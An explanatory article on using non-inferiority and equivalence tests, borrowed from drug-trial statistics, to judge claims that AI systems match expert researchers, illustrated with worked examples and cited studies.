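# Non-inferiority and equivalence tests for claims that AI matches expert researchers

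## What it means to claim that AI matches expert researchers

A non-inferiority test is a statistical method that can show that one treatment, product or system is not worse than another by more than a small amount that its users would tolerate. An equivalence test can show that the two perform about the same. Medical statisticians developed both methods for comparing drugs, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. Developers and outside evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) now make similar claims when they compare AI systems with machine-learning researchers, who design, train and test such systems.

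*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states that its AI agents "outperform human researchers" on the open problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found that the best methods AI agents devised for correcting faults such as deception in language models scored higher than the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) presents an automated reviewer of machine-learning papers with accuracy "comparable" to that of human reviewers.

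"AI matches the experts" can refer to four different claims. One is that the AI outperforms the experts. Another is that the two perform about the same. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* uses "comparable" in this sense for scores of 69% for the AI and 66% for the humans, evidently treating the gap as too small to matter. A third claim is only that the AI is no worse. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), a comparison in software reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), formally tested whether AI agents fell more than one point short of the top human performers. The weakest claim is that the AI has not been shown to differ. Chen and colleagues ran their agents 30 times starting from a researcher's idea and 30 times without one, saw no clear gap between the two sets of runs, and called the performance "similar".

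### Scores, baselines and chance

In an invented example, an AI system and a group of experts attempt the same ten machine-learning tasks, and a grading program marks every attempt from 0 to 100. The experts average 60, which is the human baseline, meaning the measured human performance that the AI is compared against. The AI averages 57. The difference d is the AI's score minus the experts' score, so here d = 57 − 60 = −3. It is negative when the experts score higher and positive when the AI does.

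Ten different tasks would have produced a different d, and so would ten different experts. This chance variation, called sampling error, affects the human baseline as well as the AI's score, which analysts sometimes overlook. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, pointed out that METR's original analysis treated each task's human completion time as exact, though it might come from only a few attempts. Accounting for the uncertainty in the human times widened the ranges around the models' horizons by 14%.

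Suppose the gap between AI and experts in the example varies from task to task with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 12 points. The standard error, which is the typical sampling error in the average gap, is then 12/√10, or about 3.8 points, which is larger than the observed shortfall of 3 points.

A significance test turns this comparison into a probability. It starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that the data may give grounds to reject. In the ordinary test for a difference, the null hypothesis is that the true d is zero. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as far from zero as the one the study found. It includes more extreme results because, as Cox (1982) explained in *Statistical significance tests*, anyone who accepts the observed data as just decisive against the null hypothesis must also accept more extreme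 data as evidence against it. In the example, p is about 0.45, which means that if the AI and the experts were equally good, a gap of 3 points or more in either direction would appear in nearly half of such studies.

Researchers conventionally call a result "significant" when p is below 0.05. They often call a clinical trial without a significant result "negative". Altman and Bland (1995) objected to this word because it wrongly implies that the trial has shown there is no difference.

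A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it gives a range of plausible values for the true d. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. For the ten tasks, the interval runs from −11.6 to +5.6, so the AI could be anywhere from far worse than the experts to somewhat better.

A false positive is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, which in the example means announcing a difference where none exists. A false negative is the failure to reject a false null hypothesis, which means missing a real difference. The 0.05 threshold limits false positives to 5% of the cases in which the null hypothesis is true. It does not limit false negatives, whose frequency depends on the number of tasks, the spread of the scores and the size of the true difference.

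A study's power is the chance that it will support the claim it tests if that claim is true. A study of ten tasks would have about a 22% chance of finding a significant difference if the AI's true shortfall were 5 points, and about a 65% chance if it were 10 points. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which would require about 48 tasks for the 5-point shortfall.

### Three questions from drug trials

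Some treatments don't need to be better than the alternative they are tested against. Most people, though, think of a clinical trial as a superiority trial, in which investigators try to show that a new treatment beats a placebo or an older drug by rejecting the null hypothesis that it is no better.

Generic drugs are the standard case for an equivalence trial. A generic that put much more of the active substance into the blood than the medicine it copies could be as unwelcome as one that put in much less, so the trial has to show that its average bioavailability is close to the original's in both directions. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) describes average bioavailability in terms of blood measurements such as the peak concentration and the total exposure over time.

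Some new treatments are cheaper, safer or easier to take than the standard one. Doctors may accept a slightly weaker drug in exchange for fewer side effects, and nobody would mind if it proved stronger. Investigators therefore need to rule out only a serious loss of benefit, so they run a non-inferiority trial. Ethics is another reason to run such trials. *Inherent Difficulties with Active Control Equivalence Studies* (Senn, 1993) considers conditions for which an at least partially effective treatment already exists. Giving some patients a placebo may then be unethical, so the new treatment has to be compared with the existing one, which is much harder to outperform than a placebo.

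Equivalence and non-inferiority trials both depend on a number that superiority trials do without. This is the margin, written Δ: the largest shortfall, fixed before anyone sees the data, that would still count as matching. With the AI in the place of the new treatment and the experts in the place of the standard one, the three questions look like this:

| Type of question | Claim to support | Null hypothesis to reject |
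|---|---|---|
| Superiority | The AI is better: d > 0 | d ≤ 0 |
| Equivalence | The two are about the same: −Δ < d < +Δ | d ≤ −Δ or d ≥ +Δ |
| Non-inferiority | The AI is not worse by Δ or more: d > −Δ | d ≤ −Δ |

In the last two rows, the null hypothesis is that a gap large enough to matter exists. Claiming sameness therefore requires evidence against that gap, which a small, noisy study will usually fail to provide. An ordinary test for a difference would probably find nothing significant in the same study, and a careless reader could mistake that for proof that the two sides are equal.

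The reversal predates its use in medicine. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) traces the test with a fixed margin to a 1959 textbook by the statistician Erich Lehmann. Dunnett and Gent (1977) and Blackwelder (1982) then used that framework to formalize how treatments are compared. Blackwelder's title, *"Proving the Null Hypothesis" in Clinical Trials*, rightly puts the first phrase in quotation marks, since no finite amount of data can prove that two treatments have exactly the same effect. Blackwelder proposed a one-sided test of a different null hypothesis, that the standard therapy is better by at least some stated amount. Rejecting it supports the claim that the new therapy, if worse at all, is worse by less than that amount.

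Drug companies commonly defended their generics with what Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, called the power approach. They ran the ordinary test for a difference, and if it found nothing significant and the study's estimated power was at least 80%, they declared the two products equivalent. Schuirmann showed that a study could fail this rule because it was more precise. In one of his examples, differences of up to 20 units counted as equivalent. A study that observed a difference of 10 units with a standard error of 6 would pass, but one that observed the same difference with a standard error of 2 would fail, because the added precision made the difference statistically significant. He favoured a procedure of two one-sided tests (TOST), one against each end of the permitted range, and it became the standard equivalence test. International guidelines for clinical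 trials in 1998 and 2000 adopted margins fixed in advance, and according to Koobs and Koning, a 2025 draft from the European Medicines Agency keeps that approach.

### Parity claims and rule-out claims

For AI research, the non-inferiority question usually matters most, because few people would object if a system did better than the experts. A parity claim therefore means that an AI system performs at least as well as a stated group of experts, or worse by no more than a stated margin. "As good as a human researcher" specifies neither the group nor the margin. The group matters because a system might equal a doctoral student but perform well below a senior scientist.

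A rule-out claim is the opposite claim, that the AI is worse than the experts by more than the margin and so has not reached expert level. People sometimes make this claim on just as little data. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the people who wrote them to grade the results. Both verdicts were clear rejections, which the researchers took as early evidence that current models cannot answer open-ended research questions that need weeks of work. But with a sample of two, it is hard to say how far the finding extends to other research questions.

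For any given margin, either the parity claim or the rule-out claim must be true, but a study may support neither. Suppose the margin in the ten-task example is 5 points. The confidence interval runs from −11.6 to +5.6, so the AI's true shortfall might be more than twice the margin or zero. The result is inconclusive and would not justify a developer's claim of parity or a critic's claim that the AI fell short.

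### Why the problem is acute in AI research

The example required 48 tasks, which is few compared with the hundreds or thousands of patients a drug trial may enrol, but in AI research each task can take an expert days. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per attempt, would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Shorter attempts are also expensive. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour for up to eight hours, or up to $1,200 per attempt. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study of people working with AI help, each participant had eight hours of active working time for a single task, which was to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model.

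Researchers use small samples to save resources. In the comparison by Wen and colleagues, the humans were two of the authors, who spent seven days tuning existing methods. Kirgis and colleagues stopped at two papers because grading in depth took days and needed experts on the exact question. Even METR's much larger set of tasks has few difficult ones, which are needed to measure the newest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

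These comparisons still have important consequences. Several leading developers have published safety policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model can do much of the work of AI research, partly because such a model could speed up the development of its own successors. A developer that wrongly rules out expert-level ability adopts these safeguards too late, while one that wrongly accepts parity adopts them before they are needed or gives research to a system that does it badly.

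Outsiders often cannot check a claim that AI matches expert researchers against better evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers.

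## Why a non-significant difference does not show parity

Claims of parity often rest on a flawed argument. Researchers compare an AI system with experts using the ordinary test for a difference, get a p-value above 0.05, and report "no significant difference". They or their readers then conclude that the AI and the experts perform equally well.

A large p-value means only that the data would be unsurprising if the AI and the experts were equal, so it does not show that they are. The same data might be just as unsurprising if the experts were much better, which the test does not assess. In *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, Halsey (2025) reminds biologists that a p-value can be evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it.

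Altman and Bland made the point in the title of their 1995 note for doctors, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. One of their examples was a trial of treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. It compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, in which doctors inject the veins to close them. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. If the difference they considered worthwhile existed, a trial of that size had a 5% chance of a significant result, which is no better than the false positive rate when there is no difference. The confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points, yet the investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

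Such mistakes can delay good treatments. Altman and Bland also described 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack, only five of which found a significant effect on deaths. When reviewers pooled the trials, they found that the drugs cut mortality by 22%. Doctors had been slow to recognize this benefit because most of the individual trials were not significant.

### Twelve tasks against fourteen

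Suppose an AI system solves 12 of 20 machine-learning tasks, and experts solve 14 of another 20 from the same pool. The solve rates are 60% and 70%, so d is −10 points. A solve rate r measured on n tasks has a variance (the square of its standard error) of r(1 − r)/n, and the variances of two independent rates add up. The standard error of d is therefore

√(0.6 × 0.4/20 + 0.7 × 0.3/20) = 0.15, or 15 points.

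The observed difference is two-thirds of a standard error from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.5. The approximate 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of −10, runs from −39 to +19 points.

Given that interval, the experts might solve 80% of such tasks and the AI 45%, or the AI might solve 70% and the experts 60%. Equal performance is only one of the many possibilities in the interval, and an expert lead of 10 points fits the data best.

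A study of this size has little power to detect even a large difference. Suppose that the experts' true success rate on such tasks is 70% and the AI's is 50%. The standard error is then about 15.2 points, so the observed gap must reach roughly 30 points, or six tasks, to be significant. With a true gap of 20 points, only about 26% of such studies would find a significant difference. In the other three-quarters, a researcher who treats "not significant" as "equal" would report parity, even though the experts solve 40% more tasks than the AI. Detecting the gap with 80% power would take about 90 tasks on each side.

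### Weak studies "find" parity more often

Under this faulty rule, the easiest way to show parity is to run a bad study. In the table, the true solve rates stay at 70% for the experts and 50% for the AI, and only the number of tasks changes.

| Tasks on each side | Chance of a significant difference | Chance of a false parity verdict | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 85% | d ± 42 points |
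| 20 | 26% | 74% | d ± 30 points |
| 50 | 55% | 45% | d ± 19 points |
| 100 | 84% | 16% | d ± 13 points |
| 200 | 99% | 1% | d ± 9 points |

Noisy grading, like a shortage of tasks, makes a real difference harder to detect. If an erratic grader doubled the task-to-task spread in the earlier ten-task example, the chance of detecting a true shortfall of 5 points would fall from 22% to about 9%. Poor measurement can also shrink the measured gap itself. A developer who hopes to announce parity therefore has a reason to recruit few experts and grade them carelessly, and such a study is also cheaper to run.

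Researchers who replicate experiments have run into this problem. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology repeated laboratory studies, including some that had reported no effect. One of its criteria counted these null results as replicated if the original and new results were both non-significant, and 11 of 15 passed. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, pointed out that researchers could almost always meet this criterion by making the new study small enough. When they instead required both studies to rule out effects larger than 0.74 standard deviations, a generous margin, only four of the 15 passed and the other 11 were inconclusive.

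### Related mistakes

Two scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, though many readers take overlap as a sign of equality. The human results in *WordPolo* (2026), a puzzle benchmark for language models, are an example. Of three people who attempted 50 puzzles, one solved 48% (95% interval 35% to 61%) and another solved 72% (58% to 83%). These intervals overlap, but if the two sets of attempts count as independent, the 24-point difference has a 95% interval of about 5 to 43 points and a p-value of about 0.01. The margin of error for the difference is smaller than the sum of the two separate margins, because the two errors will seldom both be large and in opposite directions.

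Even when a difference is not significant, overlap is weak evidence of agreement. *WordPolo* also compared four models' solve rates on 50 puzzles with their rates on 1,500. Three of the rates on the 1,500 fell inside the 50-puzzle intervals, which the researchers took as a sign that the small set was generally representative. But those intervals were up to 27 points wide, so a rate could have changed substantially and still fallen inside. The fourth model's rate was 36% on the 50 puzzles and 18% on the 1,500.

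Another mistake is to calculate a study's power afterwards by assuming that the true difference equals the observed one. For 12 of 20 against 14 of 20, this "observed power" is about 10%. It adds no information because the p-value determines it. A p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and larger p-values correspond to lower power. Among non-significant results, observed power is therefore highest when p is just above 0.05, where the evidence against equality is strongest, so high observed power does not support parity. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, warn against the practice, and Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, cites a 2001 critique of it. Power is useful for judging a non-significant result only if researchers calculate it for a difference that would matter,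 like the 20-point gap above.

Small samples can also mislead in the AI's favour. In *WordPolo*, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 62% of the 50 puzzles. If researchers had recruited only the person who solved 48%, and both rates had held over 300 puzzles, the model's lead would have been highly significant (p < 0.001). But it would still have been a lead over one person, and the third participant solved every puzzle. Extra puzzles reduce the uncertainty about the people in the study, but not about everyone else. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with humans on judgement in designing experiments, recruited 24 experts, a large number for this field. But it required only two human attempts per task and used the best one as the baseline, so an AI that wins on a task may have beaten just two people.

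A significant result from a small study also tends to overstate the true difference. In the worked example, the true gap was 20 points, but only observed gaps of about 30 or more reached significance. *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) used data from 23,551 trials to estimate that half of results with p between 0.01 and 0.05 overstated the true effect by at least 56%.

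### How common the mistake is

In medicine, claims of equivalence have often been based only on a test that found no significant difference. *Claims of equivalence in medical research* (Greene et al., 2000) reviewed 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 whose main claim was equivalence. In 67%, the investigators declared equivalence after failing to show superiority. Only 23% set a boundary for equivalence and confirmed equivalence with a suitable test. A quarter of the studies had 20 or fewer patients per group, about the size of the worked example.

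Two decades later the habit persisted in leading journals. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022) examined the abstracts of 50 superiority trials that found no significant difference. Twenty-eight concluded that the treatments did not differ, and only one acknowledged uncertainty. One example, the ORBITA trial, compared a procedure to widen narrowed heart arteries with a placebo procedure in 230 patients. The real procedure added 16.6 seconds to the time patients could exercise, with a confidence interval from −8.9 to +42.0 seconds. The investigators had designed the trial to detect a gain of 30 seconds, which lies well inside that interval, but they concluded in the abstract that the procedure did not increase exercise time by more than a placebo.

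The figures for psychology are worse, though they depend on what counts as a mistake. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) read 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimated that 76% to 85% of such articles treat the finding as showing no effect. That includes statements like "there was no difference between the groups", which some authors may mean only as a description of their sample. Counting only explicit claims about people in general lowers the estimate to 54% to 62%. Only 4% to 8% of articles discussed the possibility that the study had missed a real effect.

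Machine learning researchers have mostly measured low statistical power, which makes it possible to mistake a non-significant difference for parity, rather than the mistake itself. Card and colleagues studied language-processing experiments from before the current generation of models and estimated that only 46% of the published accuracy improvements they examined came from comparisons with adequate power. Where people rated the output of two systems, the most common design used three raters and 100 items. With typical variation between raters and items, that design could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale.

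Much larger tests of newer models have the same weakness when the differences are small. Kotawala examined MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions, and found that four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were too small for a test of that size to detect with 80% power. Allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject raised the count to six. Kotawala adds that an unresolved gap does not mean the models are equal. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers one model that gives unsafe answers to 1% of prompts and another that does so for 0.5%. Eight common safety tests, with up to 2,100 prompts each, would have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference.

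According to *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), people comparing models usually declare the higher score better without testing whether chance could explain the gap. The opposite error, treating a non-significant difference as parity, is probably a greater danger in comparisons with human experts, which usually involve tens of tasks instead of thousands.

### When a non-significant result is informative

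Some non-significant results are strong evidence that there is little or no difference. In *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results* (2023), Perneger and Gayet-Ageron examined 169 non-significant results from trials in six leading medical journals. For each result, they calculated a likelihood ratio, which here measures how much better the data fit the hypothesis that the treatment had no effect than the hypothesis that it had the effect the investigators had planned to detect. In 52% of cases, the data favoured no effect by more than 100 to 1.

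This is compatible with the finding of van Zwet and colleagues that the median trial had only 13% power. They estimated power to detect each treatment's actual effect, while Perneger and Gayet-Ageron asked about the effect investigators had hoped for. A large trial of a nearly useless drug has low power to detect the drug's tiny effect but can still rule out a big benefit.

The p-values did not reliably show which results were informative. Their correlation with the likelihood ratios was only 0.16. The ratios were high when the observed effect was near zero and the confidence interval lay far from the planned effect. They were also higher when investigators had planned for a larger effect, which is why two trials with similar results had ratios of about 1 and 9.6. Strong evidence against a large benefit therefore may not rule out a smaller, worthwhile one.

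If the AI solves 12 of 20 tasks and the experts solve 14 of 20, the observed gap of 10 points lies halfway between no gap and a 20-point expert lead, so the likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is exactly 1. If the AI instead solves 1,300 of 2,000 tasks and the experts solve 1,320 of another 2,000, the difference is −1 point and the p-value is again about 0.5. But the confidence interval runs only from −3.9 to +1.9 points, and the likelihood ratio for no gap over even a 5-point expert lead is about 28 to 1. Someone willing to tolerate a 5-point shortfall could reasonably accept parity from the larger study but not from the smaller one, though the two have the same p-value. Non-inferiority and equivalence tests formalise that judgement.

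## How non-inferiority and equivalence tests work

The null hypothesis of a non-inferiority test is d ≤ −Δ, meaning the AI falls short of the experts by Δ or more. Rejecting it supports the parity claim, d > −Δ.

Let d̂ be the difference a study observes and SE its standard error. The researcher works out how many standard errors d̂ lies above −Δ,

z = (d̂ + Δ) / SE

and rejects the null hypothesis if z is greater than 1.96. If the AI's true shortfall were exactly Δ, chance would produce such a value in 2.5% of studies. If the shortfall were larger, it would happen less often. The condition rearranges to d̂ − 1.96 × SE > −Δ, and the left-hand side is the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval. The data therefore support the parity claim when the whole interval lies above −Δ.

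The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the same rule with the signs reversed. Its *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) defines the difference as the control drug minus the test drug, so the upper limit must fall below the margin.

With a margin of 5 points, the two invented studies that both had an ordinary p-value of about 0.5 give very different results. In the large study, the AI solves 1,300 of 2,000 tasks and the experts solve 1,320 of another 2,000, so d̂ is −1 point and SE is 1.5. Then z = (−1 + 5)/1.5, or about 2.7, and the one-sided p-value is 0.004, which supports parity. In the small study, the AI solves 12 of 20 and the experts solve 14 of 20, so d̂ is −10 and SE is 15. Then z = (−10 + 5)/15, or about −0.33, and the p-value is 0.63, far too high to support parity.

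### Two one-sided tests

Schuirmann's procedure, TOST, tests the two parts of the equivalence null hypothesis, d ≤ −Δ and d ≥ +Δ. One test rejects a shortfall of Δ or more if (d̂ + Δ)/SE is large enough, and the other rejects a lead of Δ or more if (Δ − d̂)/SE is large enough. Researchers may claim equivalence only if both tests reject their null hypotheses. *TOST Equivalence Test*, a manual page for SAS's statistical software, defines the overall p-value as the larger of the two. In the study with 2,000 tasks per side, the p-values are 0.004 and 0.00003, so the overall p-value is 0.004.

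The test against −Δ is the non-inferiority test. *Equivalence Tests*, a primer on TOST, notes that a researcher can turn the equivalence procedure into a one-sided test by setting one bound to infinity.

TOST with a 5% error rate corresponds to a 90% confidence interval, not the 95% interval many people expect. Each of its two one-sided tests is run at the 5% level, which has a critical value of 1.645. Rejecting a shortfall of Δ therefore requires d̂ − 1.645 × SE > −Δ, and rejecting a lead of Δ requires d̂ + 1.645 × SE < +Δ. The left-hand sides of these inequalities are the ends of the 90% interval, which leaves out 5% on each side.

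Running two tests at 5% each still keeps the chance of falsely claiming equivalence to at most 5%, because the AI cannot be both worse than the experts by at least Δ and better by at least Δ. At most one part of the null hypothesis is therefore true, and a false claim of equivalence requires wrongly rejecting that part.

In small studies, the error rate is often far below 5% because no result could show equivalence. If the 90% interval is wider than 2Δ, it cannot fit between −Δ and +Δ. For results of 12 of 20 against 14 of 20, the interval spans about 49 points, so it is too wide even for a margin of 20 points either way, which allows only 40.

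### Why regulators ask for 2.5%

For generic drugs, the 90% interval is the accepted standard. For other trials, regulators usually want the 95% interval, which puts the error rate of each one-sided test at 2.5%. The European medicines regulator's *Points to Consider on Switching Between Superiority and Non-Inferiority* (EMEA, 2000) makes this distinction. Its draft successor, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (EMA, 2025), keeps the two-sided 95% interval as the norm for both non-inferiority and equivalence.

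One reason to use a 2.5% error rate in non-inferiority trials is consistency with ordinary two-sided tests. A two-sided test at 5% gives a useless drug only a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better than a placebo. If non-inferiority trials had a 5% error rate, a company could face a lower standard of proof just by choosing a one-sided question. In ICH E9, the international guideline on trial statistics, the FDA therefore prefers to set the error rate of one-sided tests at half the usual two-sided rate. Another reason is that a false finding of non-inferiority can put an ineffective drug on the market.

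The rule has had exceptions. The FDA approved the clot-dissolving drugs reteplase and tenecteplase after trials that used one-sided 95% intervals, which allow a 5% error rate.

The choice between a 5% and a 2.5% significance level can decide the result. marginaleffects' *Equivalence Tests*, a software tutorial, compares a concentration measured in pigs on different diets. The concentration was about 12% lower with soy than with skim milk. Ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 counted as equivalent, and the TOST p-value was 0.039, which passes at 5% but fails at 2.5%. The 90% interval for the ratio, 0.805 to 0.96, lies within the equivalence range, but the 95% interval starts at 0.79, slightly below it.

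An AI evaluator could justify either error rate, but has to choose one before seeing the data. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* recommends reading the interval and the exact p-value together, since they lead to the same decision but give different information.

### Where the interval can fall

Suppose the margin is 10 points. The 95% interval for d can lie in six positions relative to −10 and zero.

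| 95% interval for d, in points | Position | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| +3 to +15 | Above zero | The AI is superior |
| −4 to +6 | Above −10, contains zero | The AI is non-inferior |
| −7 to −1 | Between −10 and zero | The AI is non-inferior but significantly worse |
| −16 to +4 | Contains both −10 and zero | Inconclusive |
| −18 to −2 | Contains −10, below zero | The AI is significantly worse, but perhaps by less than the margin |
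| −25 to −12 | Below −10 | The AI is worse by more than the margin, so the rule-out claim holds |

An AI can be both non-inferior to experts and significantly worse than them, because "non-inferior" refers to −Δ and "significantly" refers to zero. Suppose Δ is 10 points, the AI solves 1,320 of 2,000 tasks, and the experts solve 1,400 of another 2,000. The difference is −4 points, with a confidence interval from −6.9 to −1.1. The experts are almost certainly better (p = 0.007), but their lead is almost certainly smaller than 10 points. The pig diets are a real example. At the 5% level, two diets differed significantly in the ordinary test (p = 0.015) and also passed the equivalence test.

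*Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* notes that a difference test and an equivalence test can both reject their null hypotheses, both fail to reject, or disagree. In large studies with generous margins, both will often reject, so an AI can be declared non-inferior even though the experts did significantly better. A developer who reported only "non-inferior" would hide that difference, so the report should include the confidence interval as well as the verdict.

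The word can also mislead when nobody hides anything. According to the FDA, a successful non-inferiority trial rarely justifies calling a drug "equivalent" or "similar" to the drug it was tested against. These trials mostly aim to show that a new drug works at all, and the margin may allow the loss of half the older drug's benefit. "Non-inferior to experts" means only that the AI's shortfall is smaller than Δ. The practical reasons for choosing Δ determine whether "matches" is a fair description.

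### Testing for superiority afterwards

If the interval lies above −Δ, a researcher may go on to check whether it also lies above zero, and claim superiority if it does. Running a second test usually raises the chance of a false positive, but here it doesn't. To see why, consider the possible values of d:

- If d ≤ −Δ, both claims would be false. Making either one requires the lower limit to exceed −Δ, which happens at most 2.5% of the time.
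- If d is above −Δ but not above zero, non-inferiority is true and only superiority would be false. Claiming it requires the lower limit to exceed zero, which again happens at most 2.5% of the time.
- If d is above zero, both claims are true and neither can be a false positive.

Statisticians call this a closed test procedure. The EMEA accepted the argument in 2000, and the FDA accepts it for a trial with one main outcome and one dose.

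The argument fails when there are more outcomes. A developer might test three models on four sets of tasks and announce parity for whichever combination passed. With 12 independent tests at 2.5%, the chance of at least one false claim could reach 26%. The new EMA draft is stricter than its predecessor for this reason. It requires companies to plan the superiority test in advance and include it in a procedure that limits the error rate across all their tests.

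Switching from superiority to non-inferiority is much harder to justify. A company whose drug fails to beat its rival may be tempted to declare it non-inferior instead. The arithmetic is the same, but if nobody set a margin beforehand, the company can choose one after seeing the lower limit. The EMEA observed that some value of Δ will always give the desired conclusion, and that people can often find plausible arguments for it. AI researchers would be doing the same thing if they hoped to show that a model beats experts, found no significant difference, and only then decided that a 15-point shortfall was tolerable.

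To avoid this problem, Koobs and Koning propose replacing the pass-or-fail test with a report of the smallest margin that the data support. In the earlier example of ten tasks, with an interval from −11.6 to +5.6 points, the researcher would report that the AI's shortfall is probably less than 11.6 points, and readers could decide whether that was good enough. Critics object that a margin taken from the data is guaranteed to pass its own test, and that an identical repeat of the study would confirm it only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that a bound on the shortfall is more useful to decision-makers than a pass-or-fail result at a margin they may not agree with.

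That seems right for readers who have different uses for the AI, but a developer that has promised to act at a particular level of performance still needs a fixed margin. The approach also requires choosing the confidence level in advance, because anyone who tries several levels and picks the most convenient bound loses the guarantee, unless they use methods that Koobs and Koning developed.

### Means, success rates and shared tasks

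The decision rule is the same for every kind of data, and only the standard error changes. Suppose first that the AI and the experts attempt different tasks and receive scores. With n₁ AI attempts and n₂ expert attempts, the usual formula is

SE = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores, pooled across both sides. In small samples, s is itself uncertain, so the multiplier 1.96 gives way to a larger number from the t distribution with n₁ + n₂ − 2 degrees of freedom. For ten attempts on each side, it is 2.10. If the AI averages 57, the experts average 60 and s is 20 points, the interval runs from −21.8 to +15.8.

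When the AI and the experts attempt the same tasks, the researcher can subtract the expert score from the AI score on each task and analyse the gaps. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the gaps divided by √n. In the ten-task example, that standard deviation was 12 points and the interval ran from −11.6 to +5.6, which is less than half as wide as the interval with separate tasks. Hard tasks lower both scores and easy tasks raise both, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the variation. If the AI and expert scores each have a standard deviation of 20, a standard deviation of 12 for the gaps implies a correlation of 0.82 between the two sets of scores. If the scores were uncorrelated, pairing would bring almost no benefit.

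Drug trials use a similar design, the crossover trial, in which each patient takes both treatments in random order. The FDA notes that this design can greatly reduce the number of patients needed, but that effects of the first treatment may carry over into the second period. An AI and a human can work on the same task without this problem, as long as neither sees the other's work.

For success rates on separate tasks, the standard error is the one that gave 15 points for 12 of 20 against 14 of 20. For success rates on the same n tasks, only the tasks on which the two sides disagree affect the difference. If the AI alone solves b tasks and the experts alone solve c, then

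d̂ = (b − c)/n and SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose an AI and a group of experts attempt the same 100 tasks. Both solve 60, the AI alone solves 6, the experts alone solve 10, and neither solves the other 24. The AI's success rate minus the experts' is −4 points, with an interval from −11.8 to +3.8. Ignoring the pairing would widen the interval to between −16.9 and +8.9. With a margin of 15 points, only the paired analysis supports parity, because the unpaired interval extends below −15.

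All these formulas assume independent observations, so ten runs on one task cannot replace ten tasks. They also compare only averages. An AI that scores 100 on half the tasks and 20 on the rest has the same average as experts who score 60 on everything, but the two are not interchangeable. *Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs* covers a stricter kind of test, which checks whether two treatments are interchangeable for individuals.

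### Very small samples

The formulas for success rates are unreliable when there are few attempts. If an AI fails all ten tasks, its observed success rate r is 0, so r(1 − r)/n is also 0, which implies no uncertainty about the AI's true success rate. Exact methods avoid this problem by calculating the probabilities directly.

If the AI's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

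p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |

If an AI fails all n attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is close to 3/n for larger n. After only two attempts, both failures, the AI might still succeed more than three-quarters of the time. If the AI succeeds a few times, the upper bound is the success rate at which that many successes or fewer would have a 5% chance. One success in ten attempts gives an upper bound of 39%. An AI that succeeds in all n attempts has a lower bound of 0.05^(1/n), which is 74% for ten out of ten.

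An exact non-inferiority test is simple if the experts' success rate is already known. Suppose that rate is 70% and the margin is 20 percentage points. The AI is then non-inferior if its true success rate exceeds 50%. An AI with a true rate of exactly 50% would solve at least eight of ten tasks 5.5% of the time and at least nine of ten 1.1% of the time. To pass at the 2.5% significance level, the AI must solve at least nine. An AI that solved eight would fail the test, even though its observed rate of 80% is higher than the experts' 70%.

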